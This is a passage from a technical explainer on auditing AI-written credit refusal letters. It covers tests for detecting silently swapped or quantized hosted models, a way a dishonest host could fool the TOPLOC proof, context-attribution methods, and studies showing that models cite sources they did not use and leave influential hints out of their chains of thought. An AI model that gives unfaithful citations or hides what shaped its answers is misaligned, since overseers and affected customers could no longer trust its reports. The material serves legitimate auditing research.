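If the lender erases a passage that ranked third in March, a later search of the March archive moves the fourth passage up, and the rebuilt prompt contains text that the model never received. The lender could leave an empty entry with an identifier and the dates to make the gap visible. The identifier should not be a hash of the text, as it is in LiveVectorLake, because anyone who guesses a short text can confirm it by computing the hash. Without the embedding, nobody can calculate whether the missing passage would have scored high enough to be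 retrieved for a particular letter. The lender can know whether it was retrieved only if it recorded the identifiers of the retrieved passages when the assistant wrote the letter.

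## Which model answered: changes inside hosted services

A lender can archive its own credit policy, but not a model that runs on another company's servers. Suppose that in November an auditor reruns a request from 14 March with the same prompt and gets a different letter. Random draws or rounding may explain the difference, but the host may also have changed the model, its number format, its hidden instructions or the server software, even though the lender's log shows the same product name on both dates.

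### Four changes the lender can't see

The product name may be an alias that the host points to the newest snapshot. In March it points to one that usually continues "because of your" with "late". In June the host points it to a new snapshot that favours "short", and most letters now begin with the customer's time in the job. *Wrong and More Confident* cites research by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 snapshots, while the name callers used stayed the same.

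In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn that commercial models change in ways their version names don't reflect. They cite a review of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. The reviewers could not fully reproduce any of the original results. Only five of the papers had materials complete enough to run, so changed models can't explain most of the failures.

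The host may also store the model's weights in fewer bits to save money. Verma measured some shifts after such a change that were large enough to lower "late" from 0.55 to 0.44.

Hidden instructions are text that the host adds to the lender's prompt. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested three examples, including one that told the model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty. An instruction like that could steer the letter away from the customer's debts and towards the job. The lender's log would contain the prompt it sent, without the text the host added.

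Finally, the server software can have faults. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the software from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. In the loan example, excluding "late" would raise the probability of "short" to 0.73 and of "high" to 0.27. No letter would give late payments as the first reason, but every letter would still read well.

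### Seeds, fingerprints and snapshots

According to the *Advanced usage* page of OpenAI's developer documentation, callers get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs if they send the same seed and keep every other setting the same. Responses also include a system fingerprint, a code for the server configuration. If the fingerprints of two responses differ, changes on OpenAI's side may have made the outputs differ too. The code doesn't identify the change or let the caller restore the old configuration.

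OpenAI introduced both features in November 2023 in a guide it has since archived, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*. Users report in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the older Chat Completions interface now marks the seed as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting. This is weak evidence, but a lender that relies on seeds should check whether its interface still accepts them.

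Anthropic puts the snapshot into the model's name, but it changed the naming rule with the 4.6 generation. Before then, full names included a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest snapshot. In *The next generation of Claude Models*, as it stood in October 2025, Anthropic stated that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release, and it recommended the full names. An undated name from the 4.6 generation, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to a fixed snapshot. Whether the model behind an undated name in a log could have changed therefore depends on the model's generation.

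The software that runs a fixed snapshot can still change, as the sampling bug shows. The snapshot is also available only for a limited time. Anthropic provides a list that software can query to check whether each model is active, deprecated or retired.

### Temperature settings that have no effect

*Wrong and More Confident*, an August 2026 study by the economist Piyush Akimitsu, found that a setting sent by the caller can fail to reach the model. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had four versions, with or without an irrelevant passage and with or without a request to explain the answer. Every model was to answer every version five times, for a total of 45,600 responses. Akimitsu sent every request with the temperature set to zero through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to the companies hosting the models.

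The temperature setting had no effect on some of the models. OpenAI's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 family, don't support it, and OpenAI's own interface returns an error if a request includes it. OpenRouter accepts the request and drops the setting without a warning. Akimitsu tested this in June 2026 by requesting a temperature of 1.5 from GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter, and the model returned a normal answer. One normal answer isn't enough to tell what temperature the model used, so the conclusion rests mainly on OpenAI's rejection of the setting.

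DeepSeek R1 accepts a temperature setting, but it has no effect. When Akimitsu sent R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero, both final answers were correct, but the derivations differed, and so did the length of the reasoning, by about 13%. In pilot runs, R1's final answer changed between repeats in about one case in five. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash applies the setting, but its answer also changed occasionally.

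A lender whose log records "temperature 0" might blame rounding for two different letters when the model was sampling at its default temperature. Checking for near-ties between tokens would also be difficult without token probabilities. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models on its cloud, which Akimitsu quotes, lists these probabilities among the features that reasoning models don't support.

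A gateway can also send identical requests to different hosts. One host of DeepSeek R1 cut off responses at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000, and the model's reasoning counted towards these limits. The same request could therefore produce a complete letter on one host and a truncated one on the other. Akimitsu excluded hosts with low limits for 12 models and checked why each response had ended.

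### Comparing samples of outputs

An outsider can test whether a service runs the model it advertises by comparing many of its outputs with outputs from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version of this test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect an average of ten outputs per prompt from the trusted copy and from the service.
2. Compare pairs of outputs to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
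3. Compute the distance between the two samples from the average number of matches:

distance = matches within the trusted sample + matches within the service's sample − 2 × matches between the samples

4. Shuffle the outputs between the two samples many times and recompute the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

In the loan example, suppose the trusted copy runs at temperature 1 and the service secretly runs at 0.5. The word after "because of your" is the same in two letters from the trusted copy with probability 0.424, in two from the service with probability 0.566, and in one from each with probability 0.476. The distance is 0.424 + 0.566 − 2 × 0.476 = 0.038. It would be zero if the trusted copy and the service gave each word the same probability.

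The test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. With texts of 50 tokens, it detected quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much weaker at telling FP16 from FP32. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, which is necessary for models with different vocabularies, the test always distinguished models from different families. In the comparison closest to detecting a new snapshot, it distinguished Llama-3 8B from its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, in 76% of trials.

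In summer 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. At the test's 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that alter the outputs. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded and whose services passed every test.

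The result doesn't show what changed or whether the letters got worse. A lender that uses a closed model also has no trusted copy of the model, so it can only compare the service's current outputs with earlier ones. If it saved 250 letters in March, it could compare them with 250 new letters in June. This could show that the service had changed, but not which version wrote a particular letter.

Later tests compare different features of the outputs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one output per prompt from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It checks how the service's tokens rank among the trusted model's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. The test couldn't reliably tell 8-bit models from unquantized ones.

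*AgentProv* (2026) compares models by the tools they choose in response to a fixed set of prompts. For each prompt, it measures how often each model chose each tool, then adds up the squared differences between those shares. With enough samples, this detects any difference in tool choice on those prompts, but no other changes. A lender could adapt the method by sorting letters by the reasons they give. The test would then detect a shift in the stated reason from debt to time in the job, but not a change in wording alone.

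### Recognising a model from its answers

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, identify models from ordinary requests and answers, without any special test prompts. They first collect labelled answers from every model that might be the source. Their main collection contains answers from 100 models to 500 prompts, mostly about software work. The method then works as follows:

1. A second language model, which stays unchanged, reads the request and the answer.
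2. The software takes this model's internal numbers for each token of the answer and computes two summaries, their average and how they change from the beginning of the answer to the end.
3. A simple classifier, trained on the labelled answers, turns the summaries into a probability for each of the 100 models.
4. If there are several answers from the same source, the software adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and picks the model with the highest total.

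Adding logarithms lets weak evidence accumulate. If each answer favours one model over another by only 60 to 40, ten such answers favour it by (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

With the best reading model, the method picked the right source 50.4% of the time from one answer and 96.2% from 100, compared with 1% for guessing. With 100 answers, it made errors only between models in the same family, such as two Qwen models. These errors matter most to a lender who suspects a new snapshot.

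Accuracy fell sharply when the texts differed from the labelled ones. It was 50.5% with 100 answers cut to 64 tokens each, and 15.9% when they were cut to 32. On mathematics prompts it was 33.0%. A lender would therefore need labelled refusal letters from each candidate model. READER also always picks one of the models it knows, even if the host has switched to an unknown model or gradually altered a known one.

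### Recomputing a recorded answer

Anyone who has the model's weights can check a recorded letter by running the prompt and the letter through the model again. This is much faster than writing the letter, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The recomputed numbers won't match exactly because of rounding, so the check needs a tolerance.

Ong and colleagues developed TOPLOC, a method in which the host saves a small proof while the model writes. After every 32 tokens, the host takes the list of numbers from the model's last layer and keeps the 128 largest in magnitude, along with their positions. It keeps the largest because rounding disturbs them less than small numbers, which often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling out. The host encodes the values and positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, while storing the full lists for 32 tokens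 of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262,000 bytes. The proofs for a 200-word letter would take about 2.5 kilobytes.

The checker computes its own 128 largest values and compares them with the saved ones. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and significant digits. The checker rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents don't match, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

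| What differed between host and checker | Exponents that didn't match, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the attention software | at most 28 |
| A hidden instruction | at least 67 |
| The model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues set the limits after studying error measurements from the same experiments, so the error rate could be higher on new models and hardware. A 16-bit run always failed a 32-bit check, but 8-bit and 16-bit runs were hard to tell apart. Small changes to the prompt or slight extra training are also hard to detect.

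*INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model on computers belonging to many different owners and used TOPLOC to check the computers' work. Checkers could examine a random selection of outputs without the owners knowing which ones, and owners lost rewards if a check failed.

A dishonest host can get around the method by writing the letter with a cheap model and then running the finished text through the advertised one to compute the proof. The proof would pass because it covers only the advertised model's internal numbers for that text, not how the host picked the tokens.

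Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of tokens as well. The checker needs the weights, the prompt, the letter, the sampling settings, the seed and the host's sampling procedure, but the host doesn't have to save a proof. For servers that use Gumbel-max sampling, the checker repeats the draw for each token and compares the token c in the letter with the token v that it would have picked itself:

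score = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T g꜀)

Here ℓ is a token's logit, g its random number and T the temperature. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Suppose the totals are 2.30 for "late", 2.25 for "short" and 0.30 for "high". If the letter contains "short", the score is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it contains "high", the score is 2.00, which suggests a different model or different settings. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the scores of runs known to be correct.

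With false alarms limited to 1%, the test reliably detected a 4-bit model or a wrong seed from 100 to 500 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the calculations for earlier tokens were stored in 8 bits. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score reliably detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the host and checker had matching hardware and software, but not when they used different GPUs.

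Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly on a different server program changed the scores about as much as the 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison for this model, but a user who only wanted the right weights might accept the program.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's activations. It detected a 4-bit model from two tokens and needs no seed. However, the host has to save the copies and, as with TOPLOC, they don't show how the host picked the tokens.

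Neither version has been tested on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Both also need the weights, so a lender can't use them on a closed model, although the host could. With open models, a lender doesn't need a seed if it sends test requests at temperature zero, but a dishonest host could run the advertised model only for those requests.

### After a model has been retired

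When a host retires a model whose weights are not public, only the host can still run it. A lender can no longer collect trusted outputs for a statistical test or labelled letters for READER. It can still read a stored TOPLOC proof, but nobody outside the host can recompute the numbers to compare it with. If the weights are public, anyone who kept a copy can still run the model.

The lender also can no longer remove passage C and rerun the request, or resample the letter to see how often the model would have given the same reason. Running these experiments on a newer model would provide only indirect evidence about the old one, because the newer model may respond differently.

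The lender can still analyse what it saved while the model was running. If it has samples of letters from February and April, it can test whether the service changed between those months. If someone collected labelled letters from the old model in time, the lender could use READER to compare the March letters with them. If the lender kept only the letter of 14 March and a product name, it can't establish which snapshot produced it.

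## Tracing an explanation back to its sources

Suppose the host still runs the model that wrote the letter of 14 March, and someone has kept the full prompt, the settings and the seed. The lender can then list everything that went into the letter, but it can't tell why the letter mentions the customer's eight months in their current job.

### Why a complete record isn't enough

Each word the model writes depends on the whole prompt, the text written so far and the model's weights. The calculation mixes these from the first layers onwards, and no step labels one passage as the origin of a word.

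The sources also overlap. Passage C could have prompted the sentence about the job, but the model's training data probably also included many refusal letters that give this reason. If either would have been enough to produce the sentence, there is no single answer to which one it came from.

A source can also influence a statement without supporting it, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues point out in *ContextCite* (2024). If the model misread passage A's limit on debt payments as 14% of income instead of 40%, the passage would have caused a statement that it contradicts.

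### Citations written by the model

The lender could tell the model to cite a passage after each sentence. The model generates these citations the same way as the rest of the text, so they can be wrong in the same ways.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. If a model writes from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader who checks the passage against the statement will find nothing wrong.

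To look for such citations, the researchers copied a cited phrase, usually two to four words long, from an answer into another passage and had the model, Command R+, answer again. Adding "Emperor penguin" to an unrelated passage doesn't make it a source on penguins. The model still cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when the search had retrieved it but the first answer hadn't cited it. These figures cover only the answers in which the phrase appeared again.

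Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. When they altered passages that were retrieved but not cited, the model kept its answer but cited the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

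They also checked how often the model cited each passage without the added words. This matters most for passages that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The model cited all of these passages before the change and cited them in 79% to 90% of cases afterward. For uncited passages, the rate without the added words is zero by design, so this check can't explain why 57% fell to about 14%. The different models, prompts and ways of counting are more likely reasons.

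Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third moved them slightly more often. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points or more.

The planting test shows that citations can follow surface wording, but not how often an answer comes from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured this by changing facts:

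1. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again. If the answer contains the false value, the model used the passages. If it contains the original value, the model used its memory.

The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share also depended on how far the new value was from the true one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5% when a year was changed by two to five years and 17.6% when it was changed by 120 to 200. A model may therefore use a passage when the passage is plausible and answer from memory when it isn't. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

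The lender could run a similar test by changing "less than a year" in passage C to "less than six months". The customer's eight months would then no longer count against the application. If new letters still gave the job as a reason, the sentence probably wouldn't depend on the rule in passage C.

Many systems check citations with a second model that judges whether the passage supports the sentence. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, such checkers did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. The researchers had edited the original value out of every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the answers from memory, but the checkers failed to detect the contradiction. The researchers' explanation, that a model picks citations that agree with what it has written, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

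### Removing one passage at a time

Removal measures influence without relying on the model's citations. The software takes a passage out of the prompt and calculates how much less likely the recorded text becomes:

score(i) = log p(text | all passages) − log p(text | all passages except i)

The software runs the changed prompt, followed by the recorded letter, through the model and reads off the probability of each token in the letter, without generating new text. To score a single phrase, it keeps the part of the letter before that phrase unchanged.

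Suppose the phrase "short time in your current job" has a probability of 0.60 with all three passages in the prompt.

| Passage removed | Probability of the phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| A (debt payments) | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| B (late payments) | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| C (time in the job) | 0.06 | 2.30 |

Removing passage C makes the phrase ten times less likely, so its score is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30. Passage A has a slightly negative score because it contains a competing reason.

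Suppose the search had returned passage C′ instead of passage A. C′ comes from a summary for branch staff and repeats the rule in C almost word for word.

| Passage removed | Probability of the phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | |
| B | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| C′ | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| C and C′ | 0.06 | 2.34 |

C and C′ each score almost zero because removing one leaves the other in the prompt. A lender that removed only one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the phrase depends heavily on the rule they share.

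*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents. They solve this by averaging each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could enter the prompt. If passage B stays in place to keep the example short, there are two orders. If C comes first, it adds 2.32 to the log probability and C′ then adds 0.02. If C′ comes first, it adds 2.30 and C then adds 0.03. The averages are 1.18 for C and 1.16 for C′, which add up to the full 2.34. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of combinations doubles with each added passage. Three passages have eight combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

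### ContextCite and its successors

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, estimates such scores from a small random sample of combinations:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random set of parts to keep, so that each part has a 50% chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability p of the recorded statement with only those parts in the prompt, and convert it to ln(p / (1 − p)).
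4. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result from the parts that were present. The weight of each part is its score.

The fitting procedure, the Lasso, pushes small weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It's also why 32 samples were enough in one example with 98 sentences.

Near-duplicates are less of a problem here, because both are missing in about a quarter of the samples. In the example with C and C′, an ordinary linear fit over their four combinations gives each a weight of about 1.6. The formula correctly predicts what happens when both are missing. But because a linear formula can't represent two passages that can substitute for each other, it also predicts that removing C alone lowers the result by 1.6, when the true figure is 0.08.

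Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two small models. With 32 samples, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one part of the context at a time. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the context as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the cost. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates single-removal scores, for example by running the removals on a smaller model, although the scores become less accurate as that model gets smaller. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid removals for new texts altogether. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and only some of these weights reveal which sources matter. Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient for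 each head:

score(source) = Σₕ θₕ × (attention weight of head h on the source)

Learning the coefficients θ takes about 64,000 passes through the model, because it uses 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as a single pass. The scores were about as good as those from many removals, while a plain average over all heads was unreliable for some models.

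### Scoring the old letter or writing new ones

All these removal methods score a text that already exists, so random sampling doesn't affect them. If the phrase about the job has a probability of 0.60 with a passage and 0.50 without it, two passes through the model show this difference, and repeating them would give the same result apart from small rounding errors.

The lender could instead generate new letters with and without the passage and count how many mention the job. Suppose the true rates are 60% with the passage and 50% without it. With 100 letters of each kind, the measured difference has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so it could easily be 0 or 20 points. The lender would need almost 400 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

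Small samples of new answers can also lead to wrong labels. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) generated four answers without a piece of information to test whether it had influenced the original answer. If the model had originally given the answer that the information suggested, they labelled the information influential when at most one of the four new answers matched, and non-influential when at least three did. They discarded cases with two matches. If a model would give the suggested answer 30% of the time without the information, this rule labels the information influential in 65% of tests and non-influential in 8%, and discards the rest. Two annotators questioned only 8 of the 100 labels they checked, so the rule worked reasonably well on short factual answers.

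Scoring has two weaknesses that generating new letters doesn't have. First, it covers only the recorded words. Without passage C, the model might give the same reason in different words, such as "you have only been with your employer for eight months", and the score would still show a large effect. Second, scoring keeps the earlier part of the letter fixed. If the letter began by saying it would discuss the customer's payments and employment, that sentence already makes a mention of the job likely, so removing passage C may hardly change the later phrase's score. The lender would then have to score the opening sentence as well.

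### The same random draws with a different input

An auditor may want to know what this customer would have read if passage C had been missing. The auditor can't find out by generating a new letter with new random draws, because those draws could change the text even if passage C were still there.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi and colleagues (2024) change the input but reuse the same random draws. Their method uses Gumbel-max sampling, which adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. In this example, the model is about to name the first reason, sampling at temperature 1.

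| | "late" | "short" | "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with passage C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Random number | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total with passage C | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Total without passage C | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Removing the passage lowers the logit for "short" from 1.5 to 0.5, and with the same random numbers, the model picks "late". If the logit had fallen only to 1.3, its total would have been 2.2 and the model would still have picked "short" for the letter.

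With the same random draws, Gumbel-max sampling always keeps the chosen word if a change of input makes it more likely relative to every alternative. Laying the probabilities end to end and picking the word where the draw falls doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a draw of 0.87 picks "short", whose stretch runs from 0.55 to 0.88. After a change of input, the probabilities are 0.30 for "late", 0.56 for "short" and 0.14 for "high". "Short" has gained on both alternatives, but its stretch now ends at 0.86, so the same draw picks "high".

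The host needs the seed to recover the random numbers. Without it, someone can sample sets of numbers that would have produced the recorded letter and see what each set gives for the changed prompt. The result depends on how the server turns random numbers into words, so two servers with identical probabilities can give different answers about the same letter, and the text alone can't show which is right. As with any shared seed, reusing the random numbers no longer keeps the letters similar after the first changed word.

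### A passage or the model's memory

A removal score near zero may mean that the passage was irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model already knew its content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied the last case in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with passages from those documents and from others held out of training. They compared the scores from four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, before and after training.

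The passage rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank-biased overlap of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from three of the methods shifted downwards after training. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. Under the removal definition, the lower score is correct, because the passage makes less difference to a model that knows the fact. But the scores become hard to interpret. When Trinh and colleagues used them to sort passages into those the model had learned and those it hadn't, the best method was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

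Abbas and colleagues found much the same with their changed facts. They measured how often a method ranked a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages, so 50% is chance. ContextCite reached 51% on the one model they ran it on, and single removals reached 54% to 67% across six models. The most successful method, which compared the model's probabilities at only the disputed value with and without the passages, averaged 79%.

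Even that method mainly measures what the model can produce from memory. One model could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of these it gave the altered value when shown the altered passages. If the lender removed all the policy passages and the assistant still gave the job as the reason, this would show that the model can supply the reason from memory, but not that it did so on 14 March. The method was also too inaccurate for practical use, because at most 45% of the answers it flagged as coming from memory actually came from memory.

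A model's hidden states may contain more information than its output probabilities. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of models that either recalled a name from memory or read it in the prompt. They report that the classifier reliably identifies the dominant source. Abbas and colleagues didn't test methods of this kind, so it's unclear how the classifier would do on their harder cases.

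### Tracing text to training documents

If the sentence about the job came from memory, the next step would be to find the training documents behind it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a text written by one of the institute's OLMo models, finds long word sequences that also occur verbatim in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The data runs to trillions of tokens, but an index lets the search finish within seconds.

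A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that the document influenced the letter. "We are unable to approve your application" may appear in thousands of training documents, and removing any one of them would probably change nothing. The method misses documents from which the model learned the same idea in other words. It also requires the complete training data, which the companies behind most hosted models don't publish.

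Influence functions estimate effects instead of looking for matches. They ask how the log probability of a text would change if a training document d had counted slightly more:

influence(d) ≈ ∇log p(text)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

The gradient ∇log p(d) is the direction to move the weights to make the document more likely, and ∇log p(text) is the same for the letter. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the finished weights. Multiplying ∇log p(d) by the inverse of H estimates how extra training on the document would change the weights. If that change points largely in the same direction as ∇log p(text), the document makes the letter more likely.

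For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) approximates it for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper reports that a document's estimated influence fell almost to zero when the document contained the key phrases in reverse order. The estimates also describe only how small changes in a document's weighting would affect one trained model, so confirming that a document was necessary would mean retraining the model without it.

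Researchers can test such methods when they know the right answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) invented 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles and trained several existing models further on them. Because the facts are invented, a model that knows one must have learned it from those articles. The test also includes decoy documents on the same topics that lack the facts needed to answer the questions, so a method can't succeed by matching topics. When the questions were disguised, for example as role-play, their own scoring model ranked the right article in its top ten more often than the best existing method did, by 13 percentage points. This is progress on finding the document that supports an answer, but a model could learn a general rule about job tenure from thousands of documents at once.

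### Asking the model for its reasons

A model's chain of thought might reveal what influenced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in as few as 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

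Young repeated the test with 12 open models, 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged the user's opinion 54% of the time, but hints that relied on consistency only 36% of the time.

Users often see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that the answer may leave out a hint that the chain of thought acknowledges, while the reverse almost never happens. Zhou and colleagues had eleven frontier models end each answer by stating which supplied information it relied on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models disclosed this in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini disclosed it in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference, so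 its statements are weak evidence of whether the suggestion changed the answer.

Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on the models' own answers, each ending with a corrected statement. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, rose from 49% to 86% for Qwen3-8B. Training the same model to mention the influence in its chain of thought left the balanced accuracy of its final statements at 50%, which is chance. The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of information. The main trained models reached 75% to 79% when given two contradictory pieces of information, a case closer to a prompt with several policy passages.

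Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict three smaller models' answers to a second question about the same text. The table shows how many more answers it predicted exactly right when it also received an explanation of the first answer.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
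|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence, found by changing the input | 10 to 17 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |

The chain of thought improved predictions the most, but this doesn't prove that it was faithful. A chain of thought from Llama-3-8B raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24 points and of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the text, and only a small part seems specific to the model that wrote the chain.

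Training can improve predictions of this kind too. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that its descriptions of how it handles certain types of request matched its behaviour. This raised the accuracy with which a second model could use the descriptions to predict which new requests the first would refuse, from 36% to 92%. Such descriptions state general rules, so they would be more useful to a lender for predicting what its assistant tends to write than for explaining one letter.

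If a language model made the credit decision itself, the customer might ask what would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested models on a similar question about their own predictions of people's incomes. The changes they suggested reversed the predictions 97% of the time, but were often much larger than necessary, like telling a loan applicant to pay off every debt. When the models were asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36% of their suggestions worked.

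### What the lender can claim about the letter

Each method supports a different statement about the sentence on the customer's job.

| Evidence | What the lender can say | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model cites passage C | the model named this passage, and a person can check whether it supports the sentence | the letter and the passage |
| High removal score for passage C | these words are much less likely without the passage, if the rest of the prompt and the earlier text stay the same | token probabilities for a given text |
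| Removal score near zero | these words don't need this passage, but a duplicate or the model's memory may replace it | token probabilities for a given text |
| New letters with and without passage C | the assistant gives this reason more or less often without the passage | access to the same model |
| Same draws without passage C | this letter would have given another reason, assuming a certain sampling method | the model, the sampling method and preferably the seed |
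| Match in the training data | the model may have seen this wording before | the full training data |
| High influence estimate | slightly more training on this document would probably make the words more likely | the weights and the document |
| The model's own account | the model gave this account when asked | access to the same model |

A lender that uses a closed model usually can't obtain the token probabilities of a text it supplies, so it has to generate new letters instead. A small number is enough when the effect is large. If 60% of letters mention the job when passage C is in the prompt and 6% do when it is removed, 20 letters with the passage and 20 without it will nearly always reveal the difference.

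## Repeating a run exactly

A host that has kept the prompt, the model and the seed may still fail to reproduce the letter of 14 March exactly, because other requests processed in the same batch affect the rounding. The simplest remedy is to process each request alone, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 GPU and added an eleventh request to a batch of ten. Total output rose from 845 to 931 tokens per second, so the extra request didn't slow the others down.

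Processing each request alone doesn't always make runs repeatable either. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that the default attention software on an H100 could produce different texts for the same prompt, even with nothing else in the batch. At the 280th step, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two tokens. After they turned this software off, repeated runs matched bit for bit. A host therefore has to check that each kernel gives repeatable results before addressing the effects of batching.

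### Batch-invariant kernels

Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention are the three kinds of operation in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for each so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers x that represents a token, using learned weights w:

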